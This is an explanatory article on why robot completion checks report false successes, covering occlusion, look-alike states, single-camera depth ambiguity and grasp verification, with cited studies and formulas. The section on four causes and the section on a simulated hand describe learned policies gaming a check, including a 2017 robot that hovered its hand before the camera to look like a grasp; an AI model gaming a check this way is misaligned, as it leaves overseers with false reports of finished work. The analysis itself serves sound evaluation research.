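# Why robots report success when the task has failed: hidden targets, look-alike states and delayed failures

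## What a completion check reads and when it is wrong

A robot that handles objects usually ends a task with a completion check, which decides from sensor readings whether the task is done. In a simulation, the check can use the simulator's own record of where things are. Some checks are one line of code that compares the gripper's opening with a number, while others use a large model to assess a video. All of them can reject finished work or pass unfinished work. A failed attempt that passes the check is called a false success, and it is hard to notice afterwards because the robot's log has the same entry for it as for a successful attempt.

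A robot arm has a two-finger gripper and one camera facing the table at a low angle. Someone tells the robot to put a cup in an open cardboard box. The policy, the learned model that turns images and an instruction into movements, makes the arm pick up the cup but release it four centimetres too far back. The cup hits the top of the box's rear wall and falls onto the table behind the box, where the camera can't see it. The arm withdraws and the completion check runs. The gripper is open and empty, and the image shows no cup in front of the box or beside it. The image would look the same if the cup were inside. The check returns success, and the robot reports the task done and moves on to the next cup.

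### States, observations and verdicts

The physical state s includes where the cup, the box and the arm are, what touches what, and how fast things move. The goal condition G(s) is 1 if the physical state meets the task's goal, here that the cup rests inside the box, and 0 otherwise. The sensors produce an observation o = h(s), where h represents everything that affects how the state becomes data, including the camera's position, the resolution of the joint sensors and the cardboard wall in the way. The completion check c takes this observation and returns c(o) = 1 for success or 0 for failure. A false success is an attempt with c(o) = 1 and G(s) = 0.

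The check reads the observation o, never the state s, though the usual notation can obscure this. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests robot policies around the clock with almost no human help. It writes both the true outcome and the learned success classifier as functions of the state, but the classifier receives a camera image.

Errors can therefore arise in two places. The function c may misjudge an observation that contains the answer, as when a classifier misses a cup in plain view on the table. Better training or a stricter threshold can fix that. Alternatively, h may produce an observation that omits the difference between success and failure. If the cup in the box and the cup behind it produce the same o, then c must return the same result for both, and it is wrong about one of them however good the model is. A longer observation, such as the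 whole video instead of the last frame, helps only if the added part differs between the two cases.

### What the main kinds of check read

The cheapest checks use proprioception, the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint positions, joint speeds and gripper opening. Franka Robotics' *Gripper*, the software documentation for the company's two-finger hand, contains a typical one. The programmer gives the grasp command an expected object width, and the hand closes until it meets an object or reaches that width. By Franka Robotics' definition the object counts as grasped if the distance d between the fingers satisfies

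width − inner tolerance < d < width + outer tolerance,

with both tolerances at 5 mm unless the programmer changes them. For a 60 mm cup, any distance between 55 and 65 mm will do. A jar of about the same size passes, and so does a cup that the fingers hold so high up that it is about to slip out. After the release such readings are worth even less for the box task, since open fingers show that the hand let go and leave the cup's whereabouts open.

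One kind of completion check is an image classifier, a network trained on pictures that people have labeled as finished or unfinished, which outputs yes or no. *RoboCat* (2023), a robot-learning project, used one to label data that the robot had gathered on its own and to decide when the scene needed a reset, but still counted successes by hand for the final evaluation figures. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on about 1,000 images, which take less than ten minutes to collect by steering the robot remotely. A classifier made this way is trained on only one scene, usually from one camera.

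Vision-language judges take images or video and the task instruction, and answer whether the task succeeded, so one model can serve many tasks. In an early example, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as visual question answering. They fine-tuned a general model, Flamingo, on clips that people had labelled, so that it could answer yes or no to questions such as whether the robot had successfully inserted the medium gear. They then tested Flamingo and a purpose-built classifier on footage from a camera that neither had seen in training. On the medium gear, Flamingo's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on true successes and on true failures, where guessing scores 50%) fell from 94.4% to 89.8%, while the classifier's fell from 98.4% to 53.1%. Not every model was as robust. In *Vision-Language Models for Robot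 Success Detection*, Luo (2024) fine-tuned the open model MiniGPT-4 for the same job and found that it coped better with rewording than with visual change. Current general-purpose models can judge success without robot-specific training, but far from perfectly. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested thirteen, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 77%.

In simulation, a hand-written rule can look up exact object positions. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, note that relying on exact positions confines such rules to simulation, because perception only estimates where an object is on a real table. Even in simulation, these rules still face the gap between s and o, because a rule's observation is only the few numbers that its author picked out of the simulator.

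Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, describe a task called "place object stand", whose rule returns success when the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers have received the command to open. It does not check height or contact. Their test program carried a mouse over the stand, lifted it and sent the open command. At the simulator's next time step the rule returned success, with the mouse still in the gripper 21 cm above the stand. Across 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks, they found 61 defects in such rules. Forty passed executions that did not fulfil the instruction, which they call phantom successes, and 21 rejected executions that did. *Faster and Better?* (2026) describes a similar gap in a task where the robot takes a drink out of a fridge. The rule tests only whether the drink has left the fridge region, so a juice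 carton that falls on the way out counts as a success.

### Who acts on the verdict

The robot itself is often the first to use the result of a completion check. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of a reasoning model for robots, describes success detection as the choice between retrying a failed attempt and moving to the next stage of a plan. After a false success, the robot skips the retry. If it failed to put a cup in a box and the next step is to close the box, it closes an empty box and carries out every later step as if the cup were inside. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, about a newer model in the series, calls knowing when a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics.

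Completion checks are also used to select episodes for training sets. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) points out that when a policy learns by imitation, a false success becomes a positive example, and nothing in the data marks it as a failure. The damage probably depends on how many labels are false. Du and colleagues trained two policies to insert a large gear, one on episodes selected by their Flamingo model and the other on episodes selected by the more accurate classifier. The policies succeeded in 30% and 33% of 100 trials, respectively. Du and colleagues call this result preliminary, and it compares two fairly good checks, with balanced accuracies of 95.0% and 99.1% on that task.

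Researchers also use these verdicts to compare policies. In AutoEval, each trial runs for a fixed number of steps, a classifier labels the final image as a success or failure, and the policy's score is the share of trials labeled a success. These scores had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from human-run evaluations. But when Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 trials of one policy on a task with a toy eggplant and a sink, they found three in which the scene reset had failed and the classifier had wrongly recorded a success.

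### How many reported successes are false

The number that matters to anyone relying on a success report is the false-success share, the fraction of reported successes that are false. Let p be the fraction of attempts that truly succeed, a the fraction of true successes that the check passes, and b the fraction of failures that it passes. Then

false-success share = b(1 − p) / [a·p + b(1 − p)].

The same check produces a larger share of false success reports when a robot fails more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check passes 95% of successes and 20% of failures. If a robot succeeds in 70 of 100 attempts, the check passes on average 66.5 successes and 6 failures, so about 8% of reported successes are false. If a weaker robot succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, the check passes on average 28.5 successes and 14 failures, so about 33% of reported successes are false. The check's balanced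 accuracy is 87.5% in both cases. To reduce the weaker robot's share of false reports to 5%, the check would have to pass only about 2% of failures.

The same check also understates the gap between the two robots. Their true success rates differ by 40 percentage points, but their reported rates differ by 30. Anyone who knows a and b can recover the true rate p from the reported rate r, because r = a·p + b(1 − p) rearranges to p = (r − b)/(a − b). For the weaker robot, this gives (0.425 − 0.20)/0.75 = 0.30. In practice, b is often missing. Wan and colleagues observe that benchmarks report a policy's success rate far more often than the error rate of the check used to measure it, and they ask researchers to publish false passes and false rejections separately.

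A few studies have measured how often reported successes are actually failures. Bedi ran scripted two-armed robots in simulation on cube-transfer and peg-insertion tasks, shifting the objects slightly and varying their friction so that some attempts would fail. A simple rule based on proprioception flagged successes. The true outcome came from the simulator's object positions, which the rule did not receive. Of 500 flagged episodes in each task, 238 transfers (47.6%) and 159 insertions (31.8%) had failed. Because Bedi provoked failures deliberately and used a simple rule, a working robot may be wrong less often.

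Song and colleagues repaired the faulty simulator rules and rescored the same runs of policies that other groups had released. On RoboTwin 2.0, one of the three benchmarks, the strong policy LingBot-VA had a reported success rate of 93.1%, and 3.3% of those successes were false. The weaker π0.5 had a reported rate of 46.2%, and 10.2% of its successes were false. These figures imply that b, the share of failures the original rules passed, was roughly 31% for LingBot-VA and 8% for π0.5. The rules caught a larger fraction of π0.5's failures, but it still had the larger share of false successes because it failed much more often.

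So b depends on which failures a policy tends to produce, as well as on the check. In the task "click bell", where the original rule accepts a gripper that stops above the bell, LingBot-VA kept all its successes under the repaired rule and π0.5 kept none. On another benchmark, RoboCasa365, a policy with a reported rate of 29.8% had a share of 5.1%, lower than that of policies with higher rates. The policies stayed in the same order on all three benchmarks, but some gaps between them changed. On RoboCasa365, the gap between two versions of one policy, trained on different amounts of data, grew from 3.5 points to 5.0.

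### Four causes, none of which needs deceit

Four problems commonly make a check's verdict differ from the actual outcome. The simplest is occlusion, where something, often the gripper itself or the clutter around the target, blocks the camera's view of the part of the scene the check needs. A single camera angle can also be ambiguous when the target is in full view, because a cup hovering over a box and a cup standing behind it may look the same in the image. In perceptual aliasing, two different states produce the same or nearly the same observation, such as a plug that is fully inserted and one that stops a millimetre short. In a delayed failure, the goal condition holds, or seems to hold, at the moment of the check but stops holding afterwards, as when a cup balances on the rim of the box for a second and then falls.

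The robot with the cup was trying to fill the box and missed, whereas deception would require a system that acts to make the check pass while the task stays undone. An intermediate case arises when engineers use the check's result as the reward for training. Training then favours whatever passes, and if cups behind the box pass, the policy may learn to put them there without anyone intending it. Wan and colleagues treat this separately from ordinary error, because training can reinforce a rare mistake that would otherwise average out over a set of recordings. They add that the pattern has so far appeared with language models on reasoning puzzles, and that how far a robot policy can exploit a learned check is largely unstudied.

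This definition of false success also excludes a robot that runs no check. A program that plays back a stored motion and logs "complete" when the arm stops has recorded only the end of a movement. It has no c(o) that could be right or wrong about the cup, so the remedy is to add a check.

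## When the gripper or clutter hides the target

A robot usually checks whether it has completed a step just after the gripper closes on an object or releases it, because the program then moves to the next step. The cameras' view is close to its worst at that moment. The fingers surround the object, the hand is still over the spot where the object should be, and the arm may cross the view of a camera mounted elsewhere in the workspace. A camera mounted on the wrist is closer to the object, but the fingers fill much of its image.

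In *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics* (2026), the gripper could hide a cube from the camera during the approach, and with several learned policies the cube went out of view just before the grasp. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) lists the gripper covering objects in the wrist camera's view as the biggest failure mode in one group of tests. The software rejected detections in the part of the image that the closed gripper covers, including correct ones. Its retries used the same prompts and failed in the same way.

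### How much an obstacle hides

Suppose a camera looks down at a table at elevation angle a, measured from the horizontal, and is far enough away that the angle hardly changes across the scene. An upright obstacle of height h stands on the table. The lowest line of sight that clears its top reaches the table at a distance of

h / tan(a)

behind it, and the camera sees none of the table in between. A 10 cm obstacle hides a strip about 17 cm deep at 30 degrees and about 6 cm deep at 60 degrees.

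Objects have some height of their own, so they can stick out of this blind strip. An object of height t is completely out of sight only if its far edge lies within (h − t) / tan(a) of the obstacle. Take the cup that fell behind the cardboard box, and say that the box is 20 cm tall and the cup, lying on its side, is 6 cm high and 6 cm deep. At 30 degrees the camera misses the cup entirely as long as its far edge is within 24 cm of the rear wall, so the cup could roll 18 cm away and stay invisible. The front wall hides the inside of the box by the same formula. If the box is no more than 24 cm deep, a cup lying anywhere inside it is invisible too, which is why the two outcomes give the same image. At 60 degrees the limit shrinks to about 8 cm. A cup touching the rear wall would still be out of sight, but one that had rolled 3 cm away would begin to show. (A steep view has its own weakness,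 which is judging height.)

A raised gripper also hides a strip of table, but further back. If its lower edge is at height b and its upper edge at height h, the strip runs from b / tan(a) to h / tan(a) behind it. At 45 degrees, a gripper that spans 10 to 25 cm above the table hides the strip from 10 to 25 cm behind it. Raising the gripper by 20 cm moves the strip to between 30 and 45 cm but leaves its length the same. Lifting the gripper straight up may therefore uncover the target or hide one that was visible.

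The gripper's fingers block more of a wrist camera's view the closer they are to the lens. A part of width w at distance d from the lens blocks a width of w · D / d at distance D. A 2 cm finger that is 5 cm from the lens blocks a 6 cm width of a table 15 cm away, about the width of the cup.

### What a detector returns when the target is out of sight

Missing pixels do harm mainly because an ordinary object detector has no output for flagging them. It takes an image and a phrase such as "red cup" and returns boxes, each with a confidence score. When something covers the red cup, the detector may return nothing, just as it would if there were no cup, or it may put a box on the visible object that best matches the phrase.

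*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a mild case, in which a mayonnaise bottle stood in front of the mustard bottle that the robot was supposed to pick up. The perception step merged the two bottles in the external view, and the gripper hit the mustard instead of grasping it. The perception step still identified the mustard correctly in the wrist camera's view, but the policy had no mechanism for relying on the better view. Some systems are designed to guess when the target is hidden. The model in *Obstruction reasoning for robotic grasping* (Jiao, Bortolon and colleagues, 2026) works out which objects to clear away before a grasp, and if the requested object is not visible, it infers the most plausible candidate from context. That is sensible for planning a search, where a wrong guess adds one extra move, but in a completion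 check the same guess would determine whether the robot reports success.

*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (Yuanzhi He, 2026) measures this behaviour most directly. The main experiment used simulated scenes with a named target, such as a food can, and 3 to 12 similar objects arranged in an arc between the target and a fixed camera. The study counted the target's visible pixels from the simulator's geometry, without using a detector. As the number of obstacles rose, the share of scenes with a visible target fell from 100% to 12%, but the mean confidence of Grounding DINO, a widely used detector that takes text prompts, stayed near 0.40. It reported the hidden target as present in about nine out of ten scenes because it was detecting the look-alikes in front.

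Two other models did somewhat better: OWLv2, a detector trained on matched images and text, and SAM 3, which outlines whatever fits a prompt. In the table, "on target" means the detected region overlapped the real target by more than half. The last column uses thresholds that let each detector keep at least 95% of the views in which the target was visible.

| Detector | Correlation of confidence with visibility | Mean confidence, 3 → 12 obstacles | Detections on target, 3 → 12 obstacles | Scenes with target reported present, 12 obstacles |
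|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.00 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 29% → 0% | 85% |
| OWLv2 | 0.45 | 0.12 → 0.04 | 100% → 0% | 95% |
| SAM 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.05 | 100% → 0% | 100% |

The scores of OWLv2 and SAM 3 fall as the target disappears, so they carry some information. But a threshold low enough to keep the good views also accepts nearly all the bad ones, and in the most crowded scenes none of the three models placed its region on the target. Grounding DINO's best box tended to enclose the whole cluster even when the target was in full view, so some of its errors were not caused by occlusion.

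Moving the camera to a better position raised the share of scenes with a visible target by 88 percentage points when visibility was judged by pixel count, but by only 8 points when it was judged by Grounding DINO's confidence. A robot that relied on the confidence score to decide whether a second look was worthwhile would therefore usually stay where it was.

The pattern held in 720 further scenes with nine kinds of target and randomly scattered obstacles, where visibility fell from 52% to 16% and confidence rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.51. Confidence depended more on what the object was than on how much of it showed. It averaged about 0.60 for cream cheese, which was never visible from the fixed camera, and about 0.39 for ketchup, which was visible in 88% of its scenes. Confidence can also be too low for a visible target. When He placed the obstacles in a ring that left the line of sight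 open, the target stayed visible in practically every scene, but Grounding DINO's detection rate fell from 100% to about 40%.

On real footage, confidence tracked visibility more closely, but the boxes were no more reliable. He ran Grounding DINO on 2,898 frames from forty clips of DAVIS, a video collection in which people have outlined the objects. Mean confidence fell from 0.73 when the object was fully visible to 0.53 when its visible area shrank below a third of its usual size. The detector still reported the object in 99% of the 138 frames with this much shrinkage, and 94% of those detections missed it. Look-alikes explain only some of the misses. Three clips, which supplied 39 of the 138 frames, contained a second object of the same kind, and the box never landed on the right one. In the other 99 frames, which had no look-alike, it landed on the object only 8% of the time. An object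 can also shrink in the image because it moves away, so not all 138 frames show a blocked view.

The study tests whether a target is visible and whether detectors find it. It included no robot tasks or completion checks, so applying its results to such checks is an inference, though a fairly safe one for checks that start by using a detector to locate the object. Suppose the box already holds one cup and the robot drops a second one behind the box. A detector prompted with "cup" finds the first cup, in plain view inside the box, with a high score, and the check passes.

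The written rules in a check can make this better or worse. *MALLVI* (2026), a system in which several AI agents jointly control a robot, includes a verification prompt that counts a task as successful if object A fully or partially hides object B. This rule works for a block placed on a base and seen from above, but from the side, a block that stopped in front of the base would also pass. A judging prompt in *PROVE* (2026) instead tells the model not to invent a correct placement when the target is out of view or fully covered. Its only labels are success and failure, so a properly placed cup that no camera can see presumably counts as a failure, which is safer than a false success but still wrong.

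### Deciding whether the gripper holds anything

The gripper obstructs the view most during grasp verification, when the robot must decide whether its closed gripper holds an object, because the evidence is between the fingers. Robot control software often treats the closing command as proof of a grasp. Under the operating rules in *Real2Gym* (2026), the AI agent can't accept either a closed gripper or a successful return from the software as proof that the gripper holds an object. It must inspect the camera images and the gripper reading before it lifts.

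In *Sim2Real Transfer for Vision-Based Grasp Verification*, Amargant, Hönig and Vincze (2025) tested how well a camera can tell whether a gripper is holding an object. They used Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a camera in its head. In their method, GraspCheckNet, a detector finds the gripper in the image, then a small classifier decides whether the cropped region contains an object. They trained both stages on 12,000 computer-generated pictures and tested them on 518 real ones: 158 with an empty gripper, 150 with rigid objects and 210 with deformable ones such as clothes, tissues and crisp bags. They also gave the real images to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.2 11B, without training either one for the task.

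| Share of images classified correctly | GraspCheckNet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty gripper | 74.7% | 95.0% | 48.7% |
| Rigid object | 86.7% | 95.3% | 68.7% |
| Deformable object | 82.9% | 78.1% | 60.0% |

The first row matters most for false successes, because classifying an empty gripper as full counts a failed grasp as a success. GraspCheckNet classified about a quarter of the empty grippers as full, even though its developers had lowered the threshold for calling a gripper empty from 0.5 to 0.15. If 70% of a robot's grasps succeed and its objects resemble those in the test, the formula for the false-success share gives about 11% for GraspCheckNet, 2% for GPT-4o and 26% for Llama.

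GPT-4o tended to make the opposite mistake. It called the gripper empty in 46 of the 210 images with deformable objects, and four items (a black glove, a kitchen cloth, a T-shirt and a hat) accounted for 33 of those errors. Amargant and colleagues suggest that the model was checking for a recognizable object rather than for anything at all between the fingers. It also took an average of 2.27 seconds per image, against 28 milliseconds for GraspCheckNet. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. However, the viewing conditions were favorable. The robot held its arm out and turned its head towards the gripper, and the empty grippers were fully closed. A camera can see much less of a hand deep in a bin.

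Touch can help when the camera can't see enough of the target. *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026) studies grasping in clutter with a multi-fingered hand. The policy that relied on vision often detected a bad grasp only when the lift failed, and then repeated the cycle. When the target was small and heavily covered, too little of its surface was visible to tell whether the fingers supported it. With force and touch sensing, the robot could detect weak or uneven contact and grasp again before lifting.

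### Moving the arm away, or the camera

After the robot releases an object, the simplest remedy is to withdraw the arm before checking the result. *InSight* (Wang, Osterberg and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that lets a robot practise new skills and keep its successful attempts as training data. After the last step of a plan, the software returns the gripper to a fixed home position. A vision-language model then uses two pictures from the same external camera, one taken before the attempt and one after, to decide whether the robot completed the task. Because the gripper is in the home position in both pictures, it covers roughly the same part of each, and the differences between them come mostly from the objects. The system used this check only to filter training data, and people judged success in the final tests on the real robot.

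Withdrawing the arm takes time, so frequent withdrawals slow the robot down. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that pushed objects aside until it could grasp a target, but kept blocking the view of a fixed camera. One controller needed a complete view of the scene throughout, so it pulled the arm back 16.8 times per trial on average. It succeeded in 95.0% of 40 trials and took 192.7 seconds per trial. The paper's own method, TRACE, kept pushing using whatever the camera could still see. It succeeded in 90.0% and took 67.3 seconds. If the withdrawals account for the whole difference in pushing time, each one took about nine seconds. TRACE still withdrew the arm once, at the end, to check whether the target had become graspable. That seems the right time to withdraw,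 since a wrong judgement at that point ends the attempt.

If the arm cannot move out of the way, or if clutter hides the target, the camera can move instead. In 40 of his occluded scenes, He compared one fixed view with a procedure that searched a set of candidate views and combined the three in which the target scored highest. The search raised the share of scenes in which the target could be localized from 5% to 100%, but the estimated position was within 10 cm of the true one in only 58% of scenes. A 10 cm error is larger than a cup, so an estimate that far off could show that the cup is near the box but often not that it is inside. The search also used up to 24 candidate views, and the study did not measure how long a real camera would take to visit them. A robot may need fewer, since *GraspView* (2025) tested grasping with part of the object covered and found a large gain from adding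 a single view to the first.

Withdrawing the arm does not help in the same way when the robot is checking a grasp, because the object moves with the fingers. The robot can instead bring the gripper to a set position in front of the camera, but Amargant and colleagues note that this interrupts the task and takes extra time.

### Following the object from before it disappeared

A robot that saw the object before the hand covered it can use that earlier view. *AGM* (2026) applies this to grasp verification. At the moment of the grasp, the system marks a grid of 36 points in the camera image around the gripper's position, and a tracking model follows them as the robot lifts. If the robot holds the object, points on the object should move with the hand, and a lift of 3 cm shifts them by about 16 pixels. The system confirms the grasp once its measure of the motion passes 8 pixels, so closing the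 gripper on nothing does not count as a pick. The operating rules in *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) similarly require evidence of a grasp to come from how the object responds to later movement.

Tracking becomes less reliable the longer an object stays out of sight, particularly if the robot is pushing things around in the meantime. TRACE handles this by recording an observation age for every object, which resets to zero whenever the camera sees the object and otherwise grows with each step. While an object is out of view, the policy receives its observation age, a flag that it is not visible, and the position predicted for it by a simulation run before the first push. The policy receives no observed position for the object, so it cannot treat an old sighting as current. A recurrent network carries information over from earlier steps. Without that memory, success in simulation fell from 90.7% to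 85.8%.

A remembered position does not make up for a poor detector, though. He also tried checking whether the detector's box fell where the target had been in an earlier, unobstructed view. The score is the chance that a check ranks a visible scene above an occluded one, so guessing would score 0.50. Grounding DINO scored 0.50, the same as with confidence alone, and OWLv2 scored 0.72, slightly below its 0.76 with confidence.

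### Comparing before and after

An earlier picture also shows what was already in place. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a system that supervises a robot policy while it works. A vision-language judge receives a frame from the start of the current step along with recent frames, and it may return success only if the target is visibly inside its destination and was not there at the start. The first cup placed in a box therefore does not count as success for the second. If the evidence is inconclusive, the judge returns a third answer, "running", and the robot waits. When a step is meant to uncover a hidden area, the judge must report whether that area is still covered, and must not assume that it contains what the plan expected.

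The same instructions tell the judge to look first for the target outside its destination, because it is usually easier to spot there. That check catches a cup beside the box but misses one behind it, so avoiding a false success depends mainly on the rule that the cup must be visible inside. When no camera can see into the box, this rule prevents the judge from returning success even for a well-placed cup, and once a time limit passes without visible progress, the judge has to return failure.

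Before such models existed, grasp-learning projects used a cruder image comparison that did not require seeing what was in the hand. Levine and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, collected about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months with between 6 and 14 robots, and nobody labelled the outcomes manually. Their first test used the gripper reading and counted a grasp as a success if the fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart. This test often missed thin objects, so the team added a drop test. After the attempt, the robot lifted its arm out of the camera's view and recorded an image of the bin, then opened the gripper over the bin and recorded a second image. The two images were usually identical if the hand had been empty, and differed if an object had dropped into the bin.

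*QT-Opt* (2018), a later project that trained on about 580,000 grasps, used the same comparison as its reward signal. The software subtracted one image from the other and counted a success if the difference exceeded a threshold. The researchers reviewed 28 recorded failures of their best model, which succeeded in 96% of its attempts. They found that 3 were really successes and noted that the test might miss small objects. Because they reviewed only recorded failures, the figure does not show how often the test counted an empty gripper as a success, which could happen if an object in the bin rolled over between the two pictures. The test also ends the grasp that it verifies, which was fine for robots practising over a bin of household objects, but a robot that has to deliver the cup cannot use it.

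## What a single camera angle cannot show

A completion check can misjudge where a target is even when nothing blocks the view, because an image shows an object's direction much better than its distance. When a camera faces the front of a bin, a cup in the bin and a cup in front of it differ mainly in their distance from the camera. The same is true of an object between the gripper's jaws and one behind them.

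### How an image loses distance

The usual mathematical model of a camera is a pinhole, where light from each point in the scene passes through one tiny hole and lands on a flat sensor. Let Z be a point's distance straight ahead of the hole, and X and Y its sideways and vertical offsets. The point (X, Y, Z) then appears at

(fX/Z, fY/Z),

measured in pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves both fractions unchanged. All points on a straight line through the hole, known as a ray, therefore land on the same pixel.

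An object's apparent size gives only a little information about its distance. If the camera's focal length is 600 pixels, a 6 cm wide object 1 m away appears 600 × 0.06 / 1 = 36 pixels wide. If the object moves 5 cm further back, its width becomes 600 × 0.06 / 1.05, or about 34 pixels. An object detector's box can easily be wrong by two pixels. In the image from a second camera, also 1 m away but at right angles to the first, the same movement shifts the object by 600 × 0.05 / 1 = 30 pixels. This shift is larger than the change in width by a factor of roughly the object's distance divided by its width, which is about 17 here. Small objects far from the camera are therefore the hardest to place in depth. Judging distance from apparent size also requires the object's true size, since a 6.3 cm cup at 1.05 m looks exactly as wide as a 6 cm cup at 1 m.

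Knowing that the cup stands on the table makes it much easier to locate, because each pixel then corresponds to one spot on the tabletop. With the camera looking down at 30 degrees, a cup that slides back 5 cm moves up the image by about 15 pixels. At 10 degrees, it moves up by only 5. If something may be holding the cup above the table, a pixel no longer identifies a single position. Seen from 30 degrees, a cup hanging 2.5 cm above the table is on the same line of sight as one standing about 4 cm further back. The two positions are 5 cm apart along that line, so the cup's image differs only in size, by two pixels.

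Suppose the camera looks over the low front wall of a bin. A cup that the gripper holds in the air in front of the bin can cover the same pixels as a cup on the bin's floor. If the gripper lets go, the cup drops to the table and hides part of the front wall, which a cup inside the bin could not do. But many simple checks only test whether the detector's bounding box for the cup lies within its bounding box for the bin. The bin's box includes the front wall, so a short cup standing against the outside of that wall passes the check.

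Suppose a camera faces the gripper from 1 m away, with one finger on the left and one on the right, 7 cm apart. The gap between them is 42 pixels wide in the image. The 6 cm object appears to fit in that gap whether it is between the fingers (36 pixels wide) or 5 cm behind them (34 pixels). A side view is still informative, although the nearer finger covers part of the object. If the finger is 2 cm wide, a held object sticks out on both sides of it, while an object 5 cm behind sticks out on only one side. Navasardyan and colleagues show a real case of this kind, with grapes that looked held from one of three cameras.

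### A simulated hand that only seemed to grasp

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind met the same ambiguity in 2017 while training a simulated robot from human judgments. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the method. While the robot acts, a person occasionally compares two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that shows more progress towards the goal. These choices train a reward predictor, a network that estimates what the person would prefer, and the robot learns by trial and error to raise the predictor's score. The person reviews only about 0.1% of the robot's behaviour.

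OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI says such policies "trick the evaluators", but a robot can do this without any intent to deceive. On the evaluator's screen, a hand in front of the object looked like a hand around it. Both could win approval, so the reward predictor, which was trained on evaluators' judgments, could learn to reward both. Hovering in front of the object doesn't require the precise finger placement of a real grasp, so the robot probably found it first through trial and error. Learning to grasp would then have added little to its reward.

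More judgments from the same viewpoint would probably not have helped, since the evaluators would have kept approving the same picture. More feedback is a sensible remedy for another failure that Leike and colleagues describe, in which people stopped giving feedback early in training. The predictor then overestimated the reward for situations it had never received feedback on, and a program playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. For the grasping robot, the researchers added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. OpenAI says this solved the particular problem, though it gives no figures. A second camera at the side should have worked too.

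### Where to put the second camera

How much a second camera helps depends on the angle between the two viewing directions. If that angle is θ, an object that moves a distance d along the first camera's ray shifts in the second image by about

f · d · sin(θ) / Z.

The table uses the same focal length and distance as before. The last column shows how far off the estimated depth is if the software misplaces the object by 3 pixels in the second image.

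| Angle between cameras | Shift for a 5 cm movement | Depth error from a 3-pixel mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 30 pixels | 5 mm |
| 30° | 15 pixels | 10 mm |
| 10° | 5 pixels | 29 mm |
| 5° | 3 pixels | 57 mm |

A second camera nearly parallel to the first adds little depth information, and the same obstacle often blocks both. A camera directly opposite the first also adds little, because depth information depends on the sine of the angle between the two views and sin(180°) is zero, but it can see the far side of an obstacle.

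The right position also depends on the goal condition.

| View | Can usually settle | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | Whether the cup is within the bin's outline; the order of objects on a table | Whether the cup rests in the bin or hangs above it |
| Side | Whether the cup has left the table; whether one block is on top of another | Whether the cup is in the bin or is in front of or behind it |
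| Wrist | Close detail, such as a gap between a finger and the object | Where the object is in the workspace; what happens once the hand has moved away |

In the image from an overhead camera 1 m away, a cup 5 cm above its resting place looks only about 2 pixels wider than it does at rest. The simulator rule that passed a mouse held above its stand also missed the height difference. An overhead and a side camera together measure all three coordinates, which is enough to tell whether most placement tasks succeeded if nothing blocks either view.

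*VERM* (2025) compared fixed cameras as the only input to a robot policy. The policy did better with the top camera than with the front or right one, but struggled when objects blocked each other. Cupboards were difficult with any single view because the object and the cupboard it belonged in were visible from different angles. *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) tested head cameras alongside wide-angle wrist cameras and concluded that the number of cameras matters less than whether the images show the information the task needs. Both papers tested policies, but the reasoning also applies to checks, because a check needs a view of the result just as a policy needs a view of the target.

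### Success detection with one view and with several

Few published experiments test a success detector on the same attempts with both one camera view and several. Google DeepMind reports single-view and multi-view success detection for its robotics models, but Graesser and Xu note that the two tests use different examples and are not comparable.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Guardian*. They fine-tuned a vision-language judge on pictures taken before and after each step of a task. They varied the number of views and whether the pictures were tiled into one image or given to the judge separately. The table shows how often the judge was right about whether the robot had carried out a step.

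| Format | One view | Several views |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures tiled into one image | 69% | 74% |
| Pictures given separately | 72% | 83% |

Extra views helped by 11 percentage points when the model received full-size pictures and by 5 when it received a grid. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the difference to visual clutter in the grid.

The 11-point gain is an average over several datasets, and at least two of them, RoboFail and RoboVQA, have only one view, so the gain on the others may be larger. But some of that gain may come from training rather than from the extra views at test time. The multi-view version of the judge was also more accurate at assessing plans (84%, up from 82%), although both versions were given only a single front picture for that task. Even with the extra views, the finished judge caught only 61% of failures in which the object ended up in the wrong place or state,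 compared with 96% of those in which nothing had changed.

In experiments on related abilities, adding a camera view did not always help. *SOLE-R1* (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini to reward a robot while it learned ten simple simulated tasks. The robot succeeded more often when the models received only the external camera's pictures than when they received the wrist view or both, probably because the hand blocked or filled much of the wrist view. *ROVER* (2025) tested methods in which models estimate progress from video, and all of them did best with the wrist view. They did worse with fixed cameras to the left or right of the robot, where the arm or other objects probably got in the way. A team setting up a new check would do well to test each camera on the team's own tasks first.

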